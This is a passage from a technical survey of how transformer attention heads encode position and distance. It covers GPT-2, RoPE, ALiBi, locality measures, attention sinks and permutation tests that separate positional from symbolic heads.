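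The counts suggest a progression across the layers of GPT-2 small, from mostly broad kernels in the second layer to a cluster of local ones in the third and fourth. Heads 5.0, 5.1 and 5.5, known induction heads, have nearly uniform kernels, as one would expect of heads that attend to tokens based on their content. Gibson's plots for other models use different text lengths, from 128 to 512 tokens. A uniform kernel's count grows with text length, so the counts of broad heads aren't comparable across these models.

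### The same heads from weights alone

Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, studied the first layer of the same model without running any text through it. They asked how a model joins word fragments such as "Liber" and "tarian", which requires attention to tokens that are both related and close.

GPT-2's queries include a learned bias vector, a constant added to every query. This adds two terms to the four that come from multiplying out embeddings and position vectors. Kamoda and colleagues also keep track of layer normalization, which divides each token's vector by its standard deviation σ. With everything that is equal for all keys left out, the score has six terms:

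| Query side | Key side | Effect on attention |
|---|---|---|
| Token | Token | Large |
| Position | Position | Large |
| Position | Token | Smaller |
| Token | Position | Smaller |
| Bias | Token | Large |
| Bias | Position | Large |

To measure the effects, they removed one term at a time and calculated how far the attention weights moved.

The bias–position term has no access to the query's position, so it may seem unable to express a distance. But it rises almost steadily with the key's position, and in a causal model the latest visible keys are also the nearest. Suppose the term equals *a* times *j*. Then

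$$a\,j = a\,i + a\,(j-i)$$

The first part is the same for every key, so the softmax cancels it. The second part is a penalty of *a* for each token of distance, the same form as ALiBi. GPT-2 has in effect learned an ALiBi slope from parts that have no explicit distance term. In a model that also attends to later tokens, the same term would favour the end of the text.

The position–position term is wavy and also peaks near the query. Kamoda and colleagues add the two position terms and apply a softmax, which concentrates the weight on nearby tokens and almost completely flattens the waves. They then compare the result with the average attention on OpenWebText from the token at position 500.

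The two curves are similar for head 0.7 but not for head 0.1. Kamoda and colleagues attribute the gap to the token–token term, which in head 0.1 is highest when the two tokens are identical. The current token is always identical to itself, so in a duplicate-token head this term strongly favors offset 0 in every text. A kernel built from positions alone doesn't capture this effect. Averaging keys over texts doesn't capture it either, because it breaks the link between the query's token and the key at the same position.

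Head 0.7 has a local kernel that predicts its attention well, but content also helps determine which tokens within the kernel's range get attention. The head's token–token scores pick out common English pairs better than those of the other 11 heads (0.88, where 0.5 is chance). For the fragment "iens", the highest-scoring partner among 50,257 tokens is " sap", as in "sapiens". Rarer tokens also tend to get higher bias–token scores (the rank correlation with token frequency is −0.68).

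The table also gives independent support, at least in the first layer, for Gibson's judgment by eye that kernels hardly depend on the query's token. Only the token–position term can make kernels depend on that token, and it is one of the two terms with smaller effects.

### From positions to offsets

A kernel over positions is a distance preference only if it shifts with the query, which is called translation invariance. If translation invariance held exactly, averaging the scores along each diagonal of the position grid would give one number per offset and lose no information. These numbers would form a T5-style table without the buckets.

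Gibson's plots clearly show translation invariance in GPT-2's local heads, and training seems to produce position vectors that make this invariance easy to achieve. *Positional Embeddings in a 2-layer attention-only transformer model* finds that a small model's position vectors lie along a helix. As with sinusoidal vectors, a single QK matrix could then select the same offset throughout a text. Kamoda and colleagues cite a related finding by Yamamoto and Matsuzaki that RoBERTa, which reads in both directions, learns wave-shaped position vectors that help it attend to nearby tokens.

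The pattern breaks at the first and last positions. In GPT-2, the first position vector has an unusually high variance, which changes the normalization and amplifies attention to the first token. Kamoda and colleagues suggest that this is how the model creates an attention sink. At the last position, 1,023, the position–position term is flat and close to zero. They suspect that this position is undertrained, since GPT-2 never has to predict a token after it. A kernel averaged along diagonals should leave out both positions.

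### Where the split can fail

Layer normalization prevents an exact split into token and position parts, but the error from an approximate split is small in the first layer. A revised version of Gibson's post replaces the true keys with approximate ones that do split, and the resulting attention typically differs from the true attention by about 5% of its mass. The error is probably small because the lengths of the position vectors vary only moderately after the first 100 tokens, which keeps the divisor in layer normalization fairly stable (Gibson, *Positional embeddings in GPT-2 lie near(ish) the surface of a hypersphere*, 2025).

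The assumption that the average of *E* is the same at every position is much stronger in later layers, and Gibson didn't test it. The equation for the keys always holds, because *E* can be defined as whatever is left after subtracting *P*. But the assumption would fail if texts tend to open with headlines, for instance, because the averaged keys at early positions would then partly reflect headline vocabulary.

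Models also compute kinds of position other than token position. Gibson gives the number of the current sentence as an example, and *Tiny Mech Interp Projects* suggests that much of a model's attention circuitry may consist of passing around such "emergent positional embeddings". For example, a head that always attends to the first word of the current sentence would have sharp attention in any one text, and that attention would depend only on position, not on the words. But sentences start in different places in different texts, so averaging keys by token position would blur the pattern into a broad kernel. Gibson therefore treats the later kernels as heuristics.

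Placing the same passage after introductions of different lengths would be a more direct test. If the split holds, each key in the passage should change only by the difference between two position vectors, whatever the passage is about.

The method also works for T5 and ALiBi if one adds the bias to the position scores before the softmax. Averaged keys can capture positional information that reaches a head through its content score, which would help with a weakness of the bias table described earlier.

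### Why a RoPE head has no single kernel

RoPE has no position vector to average out, and the effect of distance on the score depends on the key. Barbero and colleagues describe a head in Gemma 7B, an open model from Google, that attends to the previous token if that token is an apostrophe. Otherwise it attends to the marker that opens every text. They report typical query and key vectors for one of the head's slow pairs, which turns by about 0.0002 radians per token. Putting these into the rotation formula and dividing by √256, for Gemma's vectors of length 256, gives the pair's contribution to the score:

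| Distance | Ordinary token as key | Opening marker as key |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −5.3 | 1.6 |
| 2,000 | −7.7 | 2.0 |
| 4,000 | −8.8 | 2.1 |
| 8,000 | −6.6 | 1.3 |

The query is the same in both columns. Over the first 4,000 tokens, greater distance lowers the score for ordinary tokens and slightly raises it for the marker. This is only one pair out of 128, but no single curve over distance fits both keys. The apostrophe is another exception, since the head prefers offset −1 only when an apostrophe is there.

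The proof mentioned earlier, that any distance is the best one for some key, uses the same freedom. The key is a copy of the query with each pair rotated forward by the angle that RoPE will rotate it back over the chosen distance. The two rotations cancel in every pair only at that distance, where all the cosines equal 1.

Gibson proposes a kernel for each combination of query and key in RoPE models, and writes that the kernel often depends only weakly on the key, but gives no figures. That may be true of many heads. For the others, any single curve averages over keys that behave differently, which is one reason to score how positional and how symbolic the head is instead of fitting a curve.

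### A previous-token head from rotating pairs

RoPE can still produce heads that ignore content almost entirely. In the construction by Barbero and colleagues, every token has the same query, and every key is that query turned forward by one step of rotation. One pair with a rate of 1 radian per token is enough to see how it works. At distance *D* its score is

$$A\cos(D-1)$$

where *A* is the product of the two arrows' lengths after scaling. With *A* = 10:

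| Distance | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 5.4 | 10.0 | 5.4 | −4.2 | −9.9 | −6.5 | 2.8 | 9.6 |

If the head can attend only to distances 0 to 5, the previous token gets 98% of its attention. Previous-token heads need pairs that turn quickly, because a pair that turns by 0.0001 radians per token would give all six distances almost the same score.

Distance 7 is a problem, however, because a full turn takes only 6.28 tokens. Once that token is visible, the previous token's share drops to 59%. Longer arrows widen the gap between the two tokens' scores, and the proof by Barbero and colleagues relies on letting the arrows grow without limit. Adding a second pair also widens the gap, without needing such long arrows. The next-fastest pair in Gemma 7B turns by 0.93 radians per token, so its full turns end at different distances. With an equally strong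 second pair, the share rises to 94%. At distance 45, the first pair is almost exactly back in line, but the second points nearly the opposite way.

Barbero and colleagues also prove that a head without positional encoding can't do this on its own. Their counterexample is a text that ends with the same token twice. The two keys are identical, so neither can receive more than half of the attention. But a later head can use position information that earlier layers have written into the residual stream, as in the construction for a head with a flat bias.

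Gemma 7B appears to have learned something close to the construction. Barbero and colleagues measured the average length of each pair in the queries and keys over ten Shakespeare quotations, since these lengths limit how much the pair can contribute to the score. Most of the length is in slow pairs, but two of the 16 heads in the first layer, heads 5 and 8, stand out for using fast pairs. Head 5 attends to the current token and head 8 to the previous one. In Llama 3.1 8B, a head in the last layer that uses fast pairs also attends to the current token. Heavy use of fast pairs may therefore be a sign of a previous-token head.

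They also compared actual scores with the highest score possible for vectors of the same length. In the construction, the two are equal. For head 5, current-token scores reach roughly 70% to 80% of the maximum. For head 8, previous-token scores reach only 18% to 45%, so "strikingly similar" describes the learned solution better for head 5 than for head 8. But attention depends on the gaps between scores, and these are large. Over the seven tokens reported, the previous token scores at least 10.6 higher than the current one. With that gap, the previous token would get 83% of the attention in a text of 8,000 tokens if every other token scored no higher than the current one.

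One training result fits less neatly. Barbero and colleagues trained 2-billion-parameter Gemma models with part of the rotation removed. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error where lower is better, was as follows:

| Rotation | Wikipedia | FlanV2 (instructions) |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 4.463 | 6.443 |
| Slowest quarter removed | 4.441 | 6.442 |
| Fastest quarter removed | 4.459 | 6.468 |
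| None | 4.859 | 6.643 |

Removing the fastest pairs made almost no difference, which suggests either that they aren't essential for attending to the previous token or that doing so isn't important for prediction. The model may have built its previous-token heads from the fastest remaining pairs, which turn by about 0.1 radians per token, but Barbero and colleagues don't report whether it did. They show that Gemma 7B uses the fast pairs for positional heads, but not whether a model needs them.

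### Does RoPE favour nearby tokens?

Barbero and colleagues reject the idea that RoPE makes attention fade with distance, because the decay appears with constant queries and keys but not with Gaussian ones. With constant vectors, the query and key are aligned in every coordinate pair at distance 0, and each pair rotates out of alignment at its own rate as distance grows. With very many pairs and the usual rates, the average cosine is about 0.97 at distance 1, 0.7 at 10, 0.4 at 100 and 0.2 at 1,000. Independent Gaussian vectors show no such decay on average, because rotation doesn't change their distribution. Barbero and colleagues also tried one random query and one random key, repeated along the whole text, and again saw no clear decay, so the constant query and key must also point the same way for the decay to appear.

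In *Positional Encoding via Token-Aware Phase Attention*, Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025) argue the opposite. They define RoPE's "intrinsic distance bias" as the average score at a given distance, up to a constant factor, and prove that under certain conditions it is higher for near tokens than for far ones. The main condition is that queries and keys are positively aligned before rotation, on average over the pairs. The proof also requires that the coefficients stay within fixed bounds and that the base (10,000 in the original RoPE) and the head dimension are large enough.

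The two results don't contradict each other, as a short calculation shows. If queries and keys vary independently of each other, the average score at an offset depends only on their mean vectors:

$$\sum_m |\bar q_m|\,|\bar k_m| \cos\big(\varphi_m + (j-i)\,\theta_m\big)$$

Here *m* runs over the pairs, and φ is the angle from the mean query to the mean key. Means of zero give a flat line, which is the Gaussian case. Aligned means give decay, as in the constant case and under the assumption of Wang, Shen and colleagues. Means rotated one step apart give a peak at the previous token. RoPE by itself therefore implies no particular distance preference, which depends instead on the means a model learns.

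Wang, Shen and colleagues checked their alignment condition in layer 15 of a 7-billion-parameter model they had trained, using 1,000 pairs of positions up to about 65,000 tokens apart. The coefficient that the condition requires to be positive was always above 1. This supports the condition for one layer of one model. But the theorem only compares distances below one eighth of the fourth root of the base with distances above the base. For their base of 500,000, that means comparing distances of 2 or 3 tokens with distances of more than 500,000, which are far beyond the model's context. Their formulas contain an extra factor of 2π in every angle. Without it, the theorem would compare distances of 7 to 20 tokens with distances of more than 3 million. The check also doesn't establish that a base of 500,000 is large enough for the theorem to apply.

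Their measurement of actual scores is more informative. They sampled 10,000 pairs of scores on books, one at a distance of up to 100 tokens and the other at 10,000 to 10,100. The near score was higher by 4.1 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.85, and a difference of 4.1 multiplies a token's weight by about 60. Nearby tokens are also more likely to be relevant, so content could explain some of the difference. However, a model with their own encoding, designed to remove the bias, averaged a difference of only 0.03 on the same kind of test. This is good evidence that their RoPE model favoured near tokens overall. The figures don't separate heads, so we can't tell from them which heads have a preference or at what distance it peaks.

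### Learning the rotation rates

Standard RoPE gives every head the same rotation rates, even though a previous-token head and a head that summarizes a whole document need different ones. *AdaRoPE* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) lets each head learn its own rates and a factor that sharpens its attention as texts get longer.

They motivate this with a toy task in which a one-head model decides whether a marked token lies inside a window of positions. The model uses slower pairs for wider windows. In one example, with four pairs and a window 32 tokens wide, the standard model relies mainly on its second pair. If the base is the usual 10,000, that pair turns by 0.1 radians per token, so its cosine stays positive for about 31 tokens, almost the width of the window. When the rotation rates are learned, the model uses all four pairs and is more accurate.

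Learned rates are parameters one can read from the model, but they don't form a bias table. A rate determines how finely a pair can distinguish distances. The favoured distance also depends on the angle between query and key, which still comes from the head's matrices and its input. In the previous-token example, the weights store an angle of 1 radian, which corresponds to one token only because the pair turns by 1 radian per token. If the rate were halved, the same weights would favour offset −2. *AdaRoPE* raises this problem for methods that extend a model to longer texts by slowing the rotation equally in all heads, since heads tuned to the previous token would then favour tokens further back.

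In the trained models, the learned rates tend to be slower in deeper layers. *AdaRoPE* reports a higher average score on seven language benchmarks than the other encodings it tested, for every architecture it tried, with models of up to 2.7 billion parameters. This suggests that heads benefit from working at different scales of distance, but the main comparison also changes the sharpening factor, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the rates.

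*AdaRoPE* also measures an "effective length" for heads in Llama 3 8B, an ordinary RoPE model. The version used for these measurements has the same formula as Gibson's effective token count, but takes actual attention weights instead of a kernel. Head 13 in the first layer has an effective length of a few hundred tokens, which grows roughly in proportion to the length of the text. Head 17 in layer 29 stays between 1 and 2 at every text length tested. *AdaRoPE* calls the second head "highly localized", but the number only shows that its attention is concentrated. The head could be attending to the previous token, to the first token of the text, or to a different distant token each time.

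## Measuring locality from attention on real text

The most direct way to find out how far back a head attends is to run text through the model and record the attention weights. This works for every architecture, including those with RoPE, and doesn't require splitting the score into positional and content parts. For the same reason, you can't tell from the weights alone whether position or content produced a pattern.

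### Ways to measure distance

The fullest summary is a profile, the average attention weight at each offset. Most studies reduce it to one number per head. Vig and Belinkov (2019), in *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model*, used the mean distance between tokens, weighted by attention:

$$\bar D = \frac{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\,(i-j)}{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}}$$

The sums run over every pair of tokens in every text. A previous-token head has a mean distance of 1, but larger values are harder to interpret. For a query at the end of a 100-token text, a head that splits its attention equally between the previous token and the first one has a mean distance of 50, and a head that spreads its attention evenly over the whole text has one of 49.5.

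In *Do Transformer Attention Heads Provide Transparency in Abstractive Summarization?*, Baan, ter Hoeve and colleagues (2019) recorded how often a head's largest weight falls on a token next to the current one. A few stray weights on distant tokens don't affect this measure. But a neighbour with 3% of the attention counts as much as one with 90%, as long as no other token gets more.

The locality score of Pande, Budhraja and colleagues (2020), in *On the Importance of Local Information in Transformer Based Models*, compares a head with one that has no preference. It uses a window of five tokens: the current one and two on either side. The score is the average attention per token inside the window, divided by the average per token in the whole sentence. If the window receives a share *s* of the attention and the sentence has *T* tokens, then

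$$\text{locality} = \frac{s/5}{1/T} = \frac{sT}{5}$$

A head that attends evenly scores 1. Pande and colleagues expect about the same from an untrained head, whose weights should be roughly equal. The highest possible score depends on the length of the sentence, and so does the meaning of any threshold:

| Sentence length | Highest possible score | Share of attention needed to score 3 |
|---|---|---|
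| 10 | 2 | Impossible |
| 20 | 4 | 75% |
| 30 | 6 | 50% |
| 60 | 12 | 25% |

A task with longer sentences can therefore have more heads above 3 even if the heads give the window no more of their attention.

A newer measure compares heads' outputs instead of where they attend. *Self-attention vector output similarities reveal how machines pay attention* (2025) identifies pairs of tokens at which a head's output vectors are similar. In layer 11 of the model it studies, the average distance between such tokens is below 50 for every head except head 8, which picks out identical tokens across the entire text. This is weaker evidence of local attention than it seems. A head that averages the last 200 tokens has nearly the same output at two adjacent positions, because the two averages share 199 tokens. Its outputs would be most similar at short distances even though it attends far back.

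### Early counts of local heads

The main counts of local heads date from 2019 and 2020 and come from models that were small by current standards. Baan and colleagues trained a transformer with 32 encoder heads and 32 decoder heads to summarize news articles. They found that at least nine encoder heads and four decoder heads focus on relative position, but they don't state how often a head's largest weight must fall on a neighbour for the head to qualify. They cut the articles to 400 words, so a randomly placed largest weight would fall on one of the two neighbours only about 0.5% of the time.

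A second model, trained from different starting values, had a similar number of these heads. Other specializations were less stable. In the decoder's attention to the article, two of the second model's most specialized heads strongly favoured verbs, while none of the first model's did. Training may produce attention to neighbours more reliably than attention to a word class, though two models are a small sample.

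When Baan and colleagues inspected the heads by eye, the vast majority in the encoder seemed to focus on preceding, following or surrounding words. Nine out of 32 is only 28%, well short of a vast majority. Some of the gap may come from heads that spread their attention over several nearby tokens without favouring an immediate neighbour. Much of the evidence on positional kernels relies on judgments by eye, and the gap is also a reason to be careful with them.

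Pande and colleagues applied their score to the encoders of two translation models, with 48 heads each, and to BERT, an early language model with 144 heads that uses context from both directions. They tuned BERT for four language-understanding tasks. In four of the six tasks, including the two translation tasks in the total, more than a quarter of the heads scored above 3. These heads were spread across the layers, with fewer in the later ones. Vig and Belinkov found a similar pattern in GPT-2 small, where mean distances were greatest in the deepest layers and differed widely between heads. But they ran the model on single sentences averaging 27.7 tokens, so their figures are weak evidence of how far these heads attend in a long document.

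Pande and colleagues also scored attention to grammatically related tokens and found far fewer heads above 3. But they included only related tokens outside the five-token window. A head that matched verbs with their subjects would count as local whenever the two words were close together, so the comparison can't show that distance matters more than grammar.

The same problem affects their second test, which measured how much a layer's attention output at one token changes when the input at another token changes slightly. The output was most sensitive to tokens in the window, less to related tokens outside it, and hardly at all to the rest. The window includes the current token, which determines the query and can therefore alter every attention weight. This probably raises the measured sensitivity to local tokens.

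### How text length shapes a profile

In a causal model, even a head with no distance preference can appear local. Suppose a head always spreads its attention evenly over the visible tokens, so that each token's share shrinks as the text goes on. A distance of 1 occurs at nearly every position, including early ones where the shares are large, while a distance of 90 occurs only near the end of a 100-token text. Averaging over all pairs at a given distance gives this profile:

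| Distance | 1 | 10 | 50 | 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average weight | 4.2% | 2.5% | 1.4% | 1.0% |

The fourfold drop comes entirely from the averaging. One can avoid it by using queries at a single position, as Kamoda and colleagues did with position 500, or by dividing the profile by that of a head that spreads its attention evenly.

Length matters for heads with a real preference too, because of the dilution described earlier. *Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize* derives the weight at the preferred offset in a text of *L* tokens when attention depends only on position:

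$$w(L) = \frac{1}{1 + (L-1)\,\bar r}$$

Here $\bar r$ is the average weight at the other offsets relative to the preferred one. If it stays roughly constant as the text grows, the weight falls along a simple curve. This curve fit the measured weights with R² of 0.914, 0.926 and 0.943 for preferred distances of 1, 2 and 3 tokens, but R² was as low as 0.72 in other settings. Because the weight changes with text length, comparing heads or models by their profiles requires texts of the same length.

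### Exponential or power law

Researchers also fit curves to the decline of attention with distance. An exponential falls by the same fraction with each additional token, while a power law falls by the same fraction each time the distance doubles. The softmax turns ALiBi's linear penalty into an exponential and KERPLE's logarithmic penalty into a power law at long distances.

*Attention's Gravitational Field* (2026) notes that the two curves nearly coincide at short distances and separate only in the long tail, and suggests that this is why the logarithmic version of KERPLE did only slightly better than the other version. For the same reason, a high R² doesn't show which curve is right. An R² calculated from the raw weights depends mostly on the largest ones, which are usually at short distances, where both curves fit.

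A power law in the average over heads also needn't hold for any single head. The eight-head ALiBi model described earlier is an example. When content scores are equal and the text is long, each head's attention decays exactly exponentially with distance, but the slopes differ between heads. The average over the eight heads is 3.8% at distance 4, 1.0% at distance 16 and 0.23% at distance 64. It falls by a factor of 3.7 over the first fourfold increase in distance and 4.5 over the second. This is close to a power law, for which the two factors would be equal. An exponential that matched the first drop would fall by a factor of about 180 over the second increase. The six first-layer heads in *Contextual attention heads in the first layer of GPT-2* decay exponentially, which is compatible with a power law in an average over many heads.

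Dilution can produce a power law as well. *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* (2026) compares two runs that share a continuation and differ in what came before it, and measures how the difference in the model's internal states fades. In the first layer, the decay follows the law for a head that attends evenly. After a prompt of *P* tokens and a continuation of *t* tokens, such a head gives the prompt a share of

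$$\frac{P}{P+t}$$

The fitted *P* is about 17 for short handwritten prompts and about 30 for longer ones taken from real texts. With *P* = 17, the prompt's share is 50% after 17 more tokens, 9% after 170 and 1% after 1,700. The later part of this decline is nearly a power law, even though the head has no distance preference.

*Predicting How Transformers Attend*, a 2026 preprint, claims that the exponent of the power law in RoPE models can be calculated from only the base of the rotation rates and the length of the text. For a base of 10,000 and a text of 2,000 tokens, its formula gives an exponent of 0.75. The preprint reports tests on more than 30 models, but one of its theorems has already needed a correction. Even if the formula predicts averages well, it gives the same exponent for every head, so it can't distinguish a previous-token head from one that attends to the whole text. It also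 seems hard to reconcile with the finding that RoPE by itself implies no particular distance preference.

### Attention to the first token

In GPT-2 small, Vig and Belinkov found that 57% of all attention goes to the first token of the sentence, and some heads give it more than 97%. They leave this attention sink out of their measurements, as Gibson does.

Leaving it in can change the result completely. Suppose a head gives 57% of its attention to the first token and the other 43% to the previous one. For the hundredth token in a text, the measures are as follows:

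| Measure | First token included | First token excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Attention at offset −1 | 43% | 100% |
| Mean distance | 56.9 tokens | 1 token |
| Largest weight on a neighbour | No | Yes |

The first token distorts a profile averaged over the whole text in a different way. It is at offset −50 for one query and −90 for another, so the attention it receives appears at every distance. Fewer pairs are averaged at long distances, so the first token has more influence there. In a 100-token text, this head's average weight is 1.1% at distance 50, 5.7% at distance 90 and 57% at distance 99. A previous-token head with a sink can therefore appear to prefer the most distant tokens.

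Excluding the first token corrects this, but it also rescales the remaining attention. If a head puts 97% of its attention on the first token, the other 3% determines its profile, and the head may count as strongly local even though it moves little information from nearby tokens. Reporting the excluded share next to the profile would make such heads easy to spot.

*Emergence of Episodic Memory in Transformers* (Mistry, Bajaj et al., 2025) applies methods from human memory research to GPT-2 models of several sizes. Across attention heads, it reports recency (a preference for the latest items), primacy (a preference for the earliest) and contiguity (a tendency for one item to bring up its neighbors). Induction heads should show contiguity, since they attend to the token after an earlier copy of the current one. Mean attention distance would merge all three effects into one number. Primacy in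 GPT-2 could come largely from the attention sink, so it doesn't necessarily mean that a head retrieves anything useful from the start of the text.

### Related words are close together

The hardest problem for these measurements is that related words tend to be close together, as adjectives are to their nouns and fragments of a word are to each other. A head that responds only to content will therefore attend mostly to nearby tokens.

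Suppose a head has a flat bias table and no positional information in its content scores. It attends over 30 tokens of an invented language, one of which is related to the query and has a content score 4 higher than the rest. The related token gets 65% of the attention, and every other token gets 1.2%. The related token is the previous token 42% of the time, and each position further back is less likely.

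| Distance | Distance preference from the bias table | How often the related token is there | Observed average attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3% | 42% | 28.1% |
| 2 | 3.3% | 18% | 12.7% |
| 5 | 3.3% | 4% | 3.8% |
| 20 | 3.3% | 0.5% | 1.5% |

The head's positional bias is the same at offsets −1 and −20, although from the last column alone it looks as if the head strongly prefers nearby tokens. If content had no effect, the bias would have to be 2.9 higher at offset −1 than at offset −20 to produce the same ratio between distances 1 and 20.

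A head that attends by position can also appear to track grammar. Vig and Belinkov measured how much of each head's attention connects grammatically related words. Head 4.11, which attends to the previous token, had the highest score of all 144 heads, at 0.42, although they had expected previous-token heads to do badly. Adjacent tokens in their texts are grammatically related 42% of the time, so a head that ignores content and always attends to the previous token would get the same score.

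They could tell that the head was positional because they also measured how much attention varies between texts:

$$\text{variability} = \frac{\sum |w_{ij} - \bar w_{ij}|}{2 \sum w_{ij}}$$

Here $\bar w_{ij}$ is the average weight from position *i* to position *j* over all texts. Variability lies between 0 and 1, and Vig and Belinkov calculated it from the first ten tokens of each sentence. Head 4.11 scored 0.004, the lowest value in the model. The invented head would score about 0.5, because it attends to the previous token only when that token is related. Variability therefore separates the two explanations much better than a distance profile does.

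Low variability can still be misleading at offset 0. Head 0.1 of GPT-2 small attends mainly to the current token because that token always matches itself, so the head's variability could be low even though its attention comes from content. Kamoda and colleagues report that the head's scores from matching tokens range from about −50 to 100, while its scores from position range only from about −40 to 0.

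A head can be hard to classify even when its positional bias is known exactly. *Linear Recency Bias During Training Improves Transformers’ Fit to Reading Times* (2025) finds that ALiBi makes a model's word-by-word predictions fit human reading times better. Its analysis of the heads suggests that the different slopes may help the model track different kinds of grammatical dependency. If so, heads with steep slopes would specialize in short-range relations and heads with shallow slopes in longer ones, and both position and content would contribute to each head's attention profile.

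### Subtracting the average at each distance

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, tried to isolate what content adds. They trained models with GPT-2's architecture on strings from artificial grammars. These grammars nest phrases inside longer phrases, and a string can be hundreds of tokens long. The strings use only a few symbols, so a model can't easily use nearby symbols to tell where a phrase ends.

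Attention in these models depended mainly on distance, even in a model with absolute position vectors. Some heads focused on short distances and others on long ones. Allen-Zhu and Li then calculated each head's average weight at every distance and subtracted it from the individual weights:

$$B_{ij} = w_{ij} - \bar w_{j-i}$$

The remainder was highest for tokens at the ends of phrases and dropped quickly one token to either side. It was also higher when the query was at the end of a phrase. Among phrase ends, it was highest for the nearest ones. Allen-Zhu and Li note that this last finding might be meaningless without the subtraction, since a head that favours short distances favours the nearest example of anything.

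The concentration on phrase ends is good evidence that distance alone can't explain the pattern. The evidence for a preference for the *nearest* phrase ends is weaker, because subtraction doesn't fully remove the effect of distance. The effects of position and content on attention multiply, so the same content advantage produces a larger difference where the weight is already high. Raising a token's content score by 1 adds 24 percentage points to its attention weight if that weight was 30%, but only 1.7 points if it was 1%. If a head gave all phrase ends the same content advantage and gave nearby tokens higher position scores, the remainder would still be larger for nearby phrase ends. Comparing ratios of weights would better match how the softmax works.

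The subtracted average also mixes position with content. If related tokens are usually nearby, the average includes part of the content effect, and subtracting it removes that part too. In the invented example above, the 28.1% at distance 1 comes almost entirely from content, but this method would remove all of it as positional bias.

Allen-Zhu and Li also trained a model whose attention could depend only on relative position. On their hardest grammar, the KL divergence between its predictions and the true probabilities was 0.00093 (lower is better). The divergence was 0.00455 for ordinary GPT-2 with absolute positions, and 0.00043 for a version with relative positions and normal access to content. Attention based on distance alone was enough to learn most of this grammar, but the best model also used content. Measuring how much distance and content each contribute in a particular head requires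 varying them separately, for example by swapping tokens while keeping the positions fixed.

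## Permutation tests and probes

Urrutia, Salas and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention Behavior in Transformers*, use swaps of tokens to define positional attention. They keep the query in place and shuffle the tokens before it. A head acts positionally on a text if the attention scores stay where they are, so that the score at offset −1 is the same whichever token is there. It acts symbolically if each token takes its score along. Let $s(x, j)$ be the score that the query gives to token *x* at position *j*. For every shuffle π and every earlier position *j*, the two conditions are

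$$\text{positional: } s(x_{\pi(j)}, j) = s(x_j, j) \qquad\qquad \text{symbolic: } s(x_j, \pi(j)) = s(x_j, j)$$

Three hypothetical heads give the same scores on "the cat sat" when "sat" is the query. The third is the head from the earlier example, with content scores of 2 for "the" and 1 for "cat" and biases of −1 and 2 at their offsets.

| Head | Scores in "the cat sat" | Scores in "cat the sat" |
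|---|---|---|
| Positional | the 1, cat 3 | cat 1, the 3 |
| Symbolic | the 1, cat 3 | cat 3, the 1 |
| Content score plus bias | the 1, cat 3 | cat 0, the 4 |

You can't tell these heads apart by their attention to the two earlier words in the original text, but you can after a single swap. The third head is neither purely positional nor purely symbolic, which is probably true of most heads.

### Why a head can't be both

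Urrutia and colleagues prove that a head can only be both positional and symbolic on a text if it attends evenly to the earlier tokens. Let Δ<sub>pos</sub> be the average squared change in the score at a position when the token there changes, and Δ<sub>sym</sub> the average squared change in a token's score when the token moves. Both averages run over all shuffles and all earlier positions. If λ stands for the scores of the earlier tokens in the original text, then

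$$\mathrm{Var}(\lambda) \le \Delta_{\text{pos}} + \Delta_{\text{sym}}$$

To see why, compare the scores of two tokens, A and B, each in its own place. Getting from A's score to B's takes two steps: putting B in A's place, which changes only the token, and then moving B to its own place, which changes only the position. If both changes have little effect, the two scores must be close. This holds for any pair of tokens, so the scores are nearly equal and the softmax turns them into nearly equal weights. The shuffle leaves out the current token, so a head could give that token half of its attention and still meet both conditions.

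For a head with an additive bias, the definitions reduce to something simple. Changing the token at a position changes only the content score, and moving a token changes only the bias. It follows that

$$\Delta_{\text{pos}} = 2\,\mathrm{Var}(c) \qquad \Delta_{\text{sym}} = 2\,\mathrm{Var}(b)$$

with the variances taken over the earlier tokens. In the example they are 0.5 and 4.5, so position matters more than content. A permutation test therefore supplies the spread of the content scores, which a bias table leaves out.

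The definition shuffles the vectors that enter the head. In later layers this is different from shuffling words, because the vectors may contain positional information that moves with them. The head constructed earlier, which has no bias and finds the previous token by reading position numbers from the residual stream, counts as symbolic under the definition, as does every head without positional encoding. But if one swapped the words in the text and reran the whole model, earlier layers would write new position numbers, and the same head would count as positional.

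### Swapping names and colours

Urrutia and colleagues applied the idea to a real model, Gemma-2-2b-it, a small chat model from Google with 208 heads. They gave it a list of 256 sentences like "Alice likes the color Red", followed by a question asking for one person's colour. They chose nine evenly spaced sentences, asked about each in turn, and swapped pairs of them, apparently in the prompt itself.

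Real heads rarely meet either condition exactly, so they use graded scores. They average the attention weight over each sentence. Let $(d_1, d_2)$ be the averages at two places in the list before a swap, and $(d_1', d_2')$ the averages at the same places afterwards. The scores use cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way, regardless of their lengths:

$$\text{positional} = \cos\big((d_1', d_2'),\,(d_1, d_2)\big) \qquad \text{symbolic} = \cos\big((d_1', d_2'),\,(d_2, d_1)\big)$$

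A head's overall scores are averages over swaps, with more weight on swaps between sentences that receive very different amounts of attention.

These scores are easy to misread because a head can have a high symbolic score even when its attention doesn't depend on content. If a perfectly positional head gives one place nine times as much attention as the other, its positional score is 1 and its symbolic score is 0.22. If it gives one place twice as much, its symbolic score is 0.8.

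In Gemma-2-2b-it, heads in early layers tended to have high positional scores, and heads in late layers were more symbolic. The two scores were negatively correlated across heads. If heads differed mainly in how evenly they attend, both scores would rise and fall together, so the heads must differ mostly in whether they follow position or content. A theorem doesn't need empirical support, although Urrutia and colleagues call the correlation strong empirical support for theirs.

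The scores also depend on which sentence in the list the question is about. Symbolic behaviour predominated when it was the first sentence, but positional behaviour gradually took over as the relevant sentence moved towards the end, even though the model and type of prompt stayed the same. A label such as "positional head" is therefore reliable only for a particular input. Urrutia and colleagues repeated the analysis on two Llama 3.2 and two Qwen2 models, but always with the name-colour task, so it is unclear how the same heads would score on ordinary prose.

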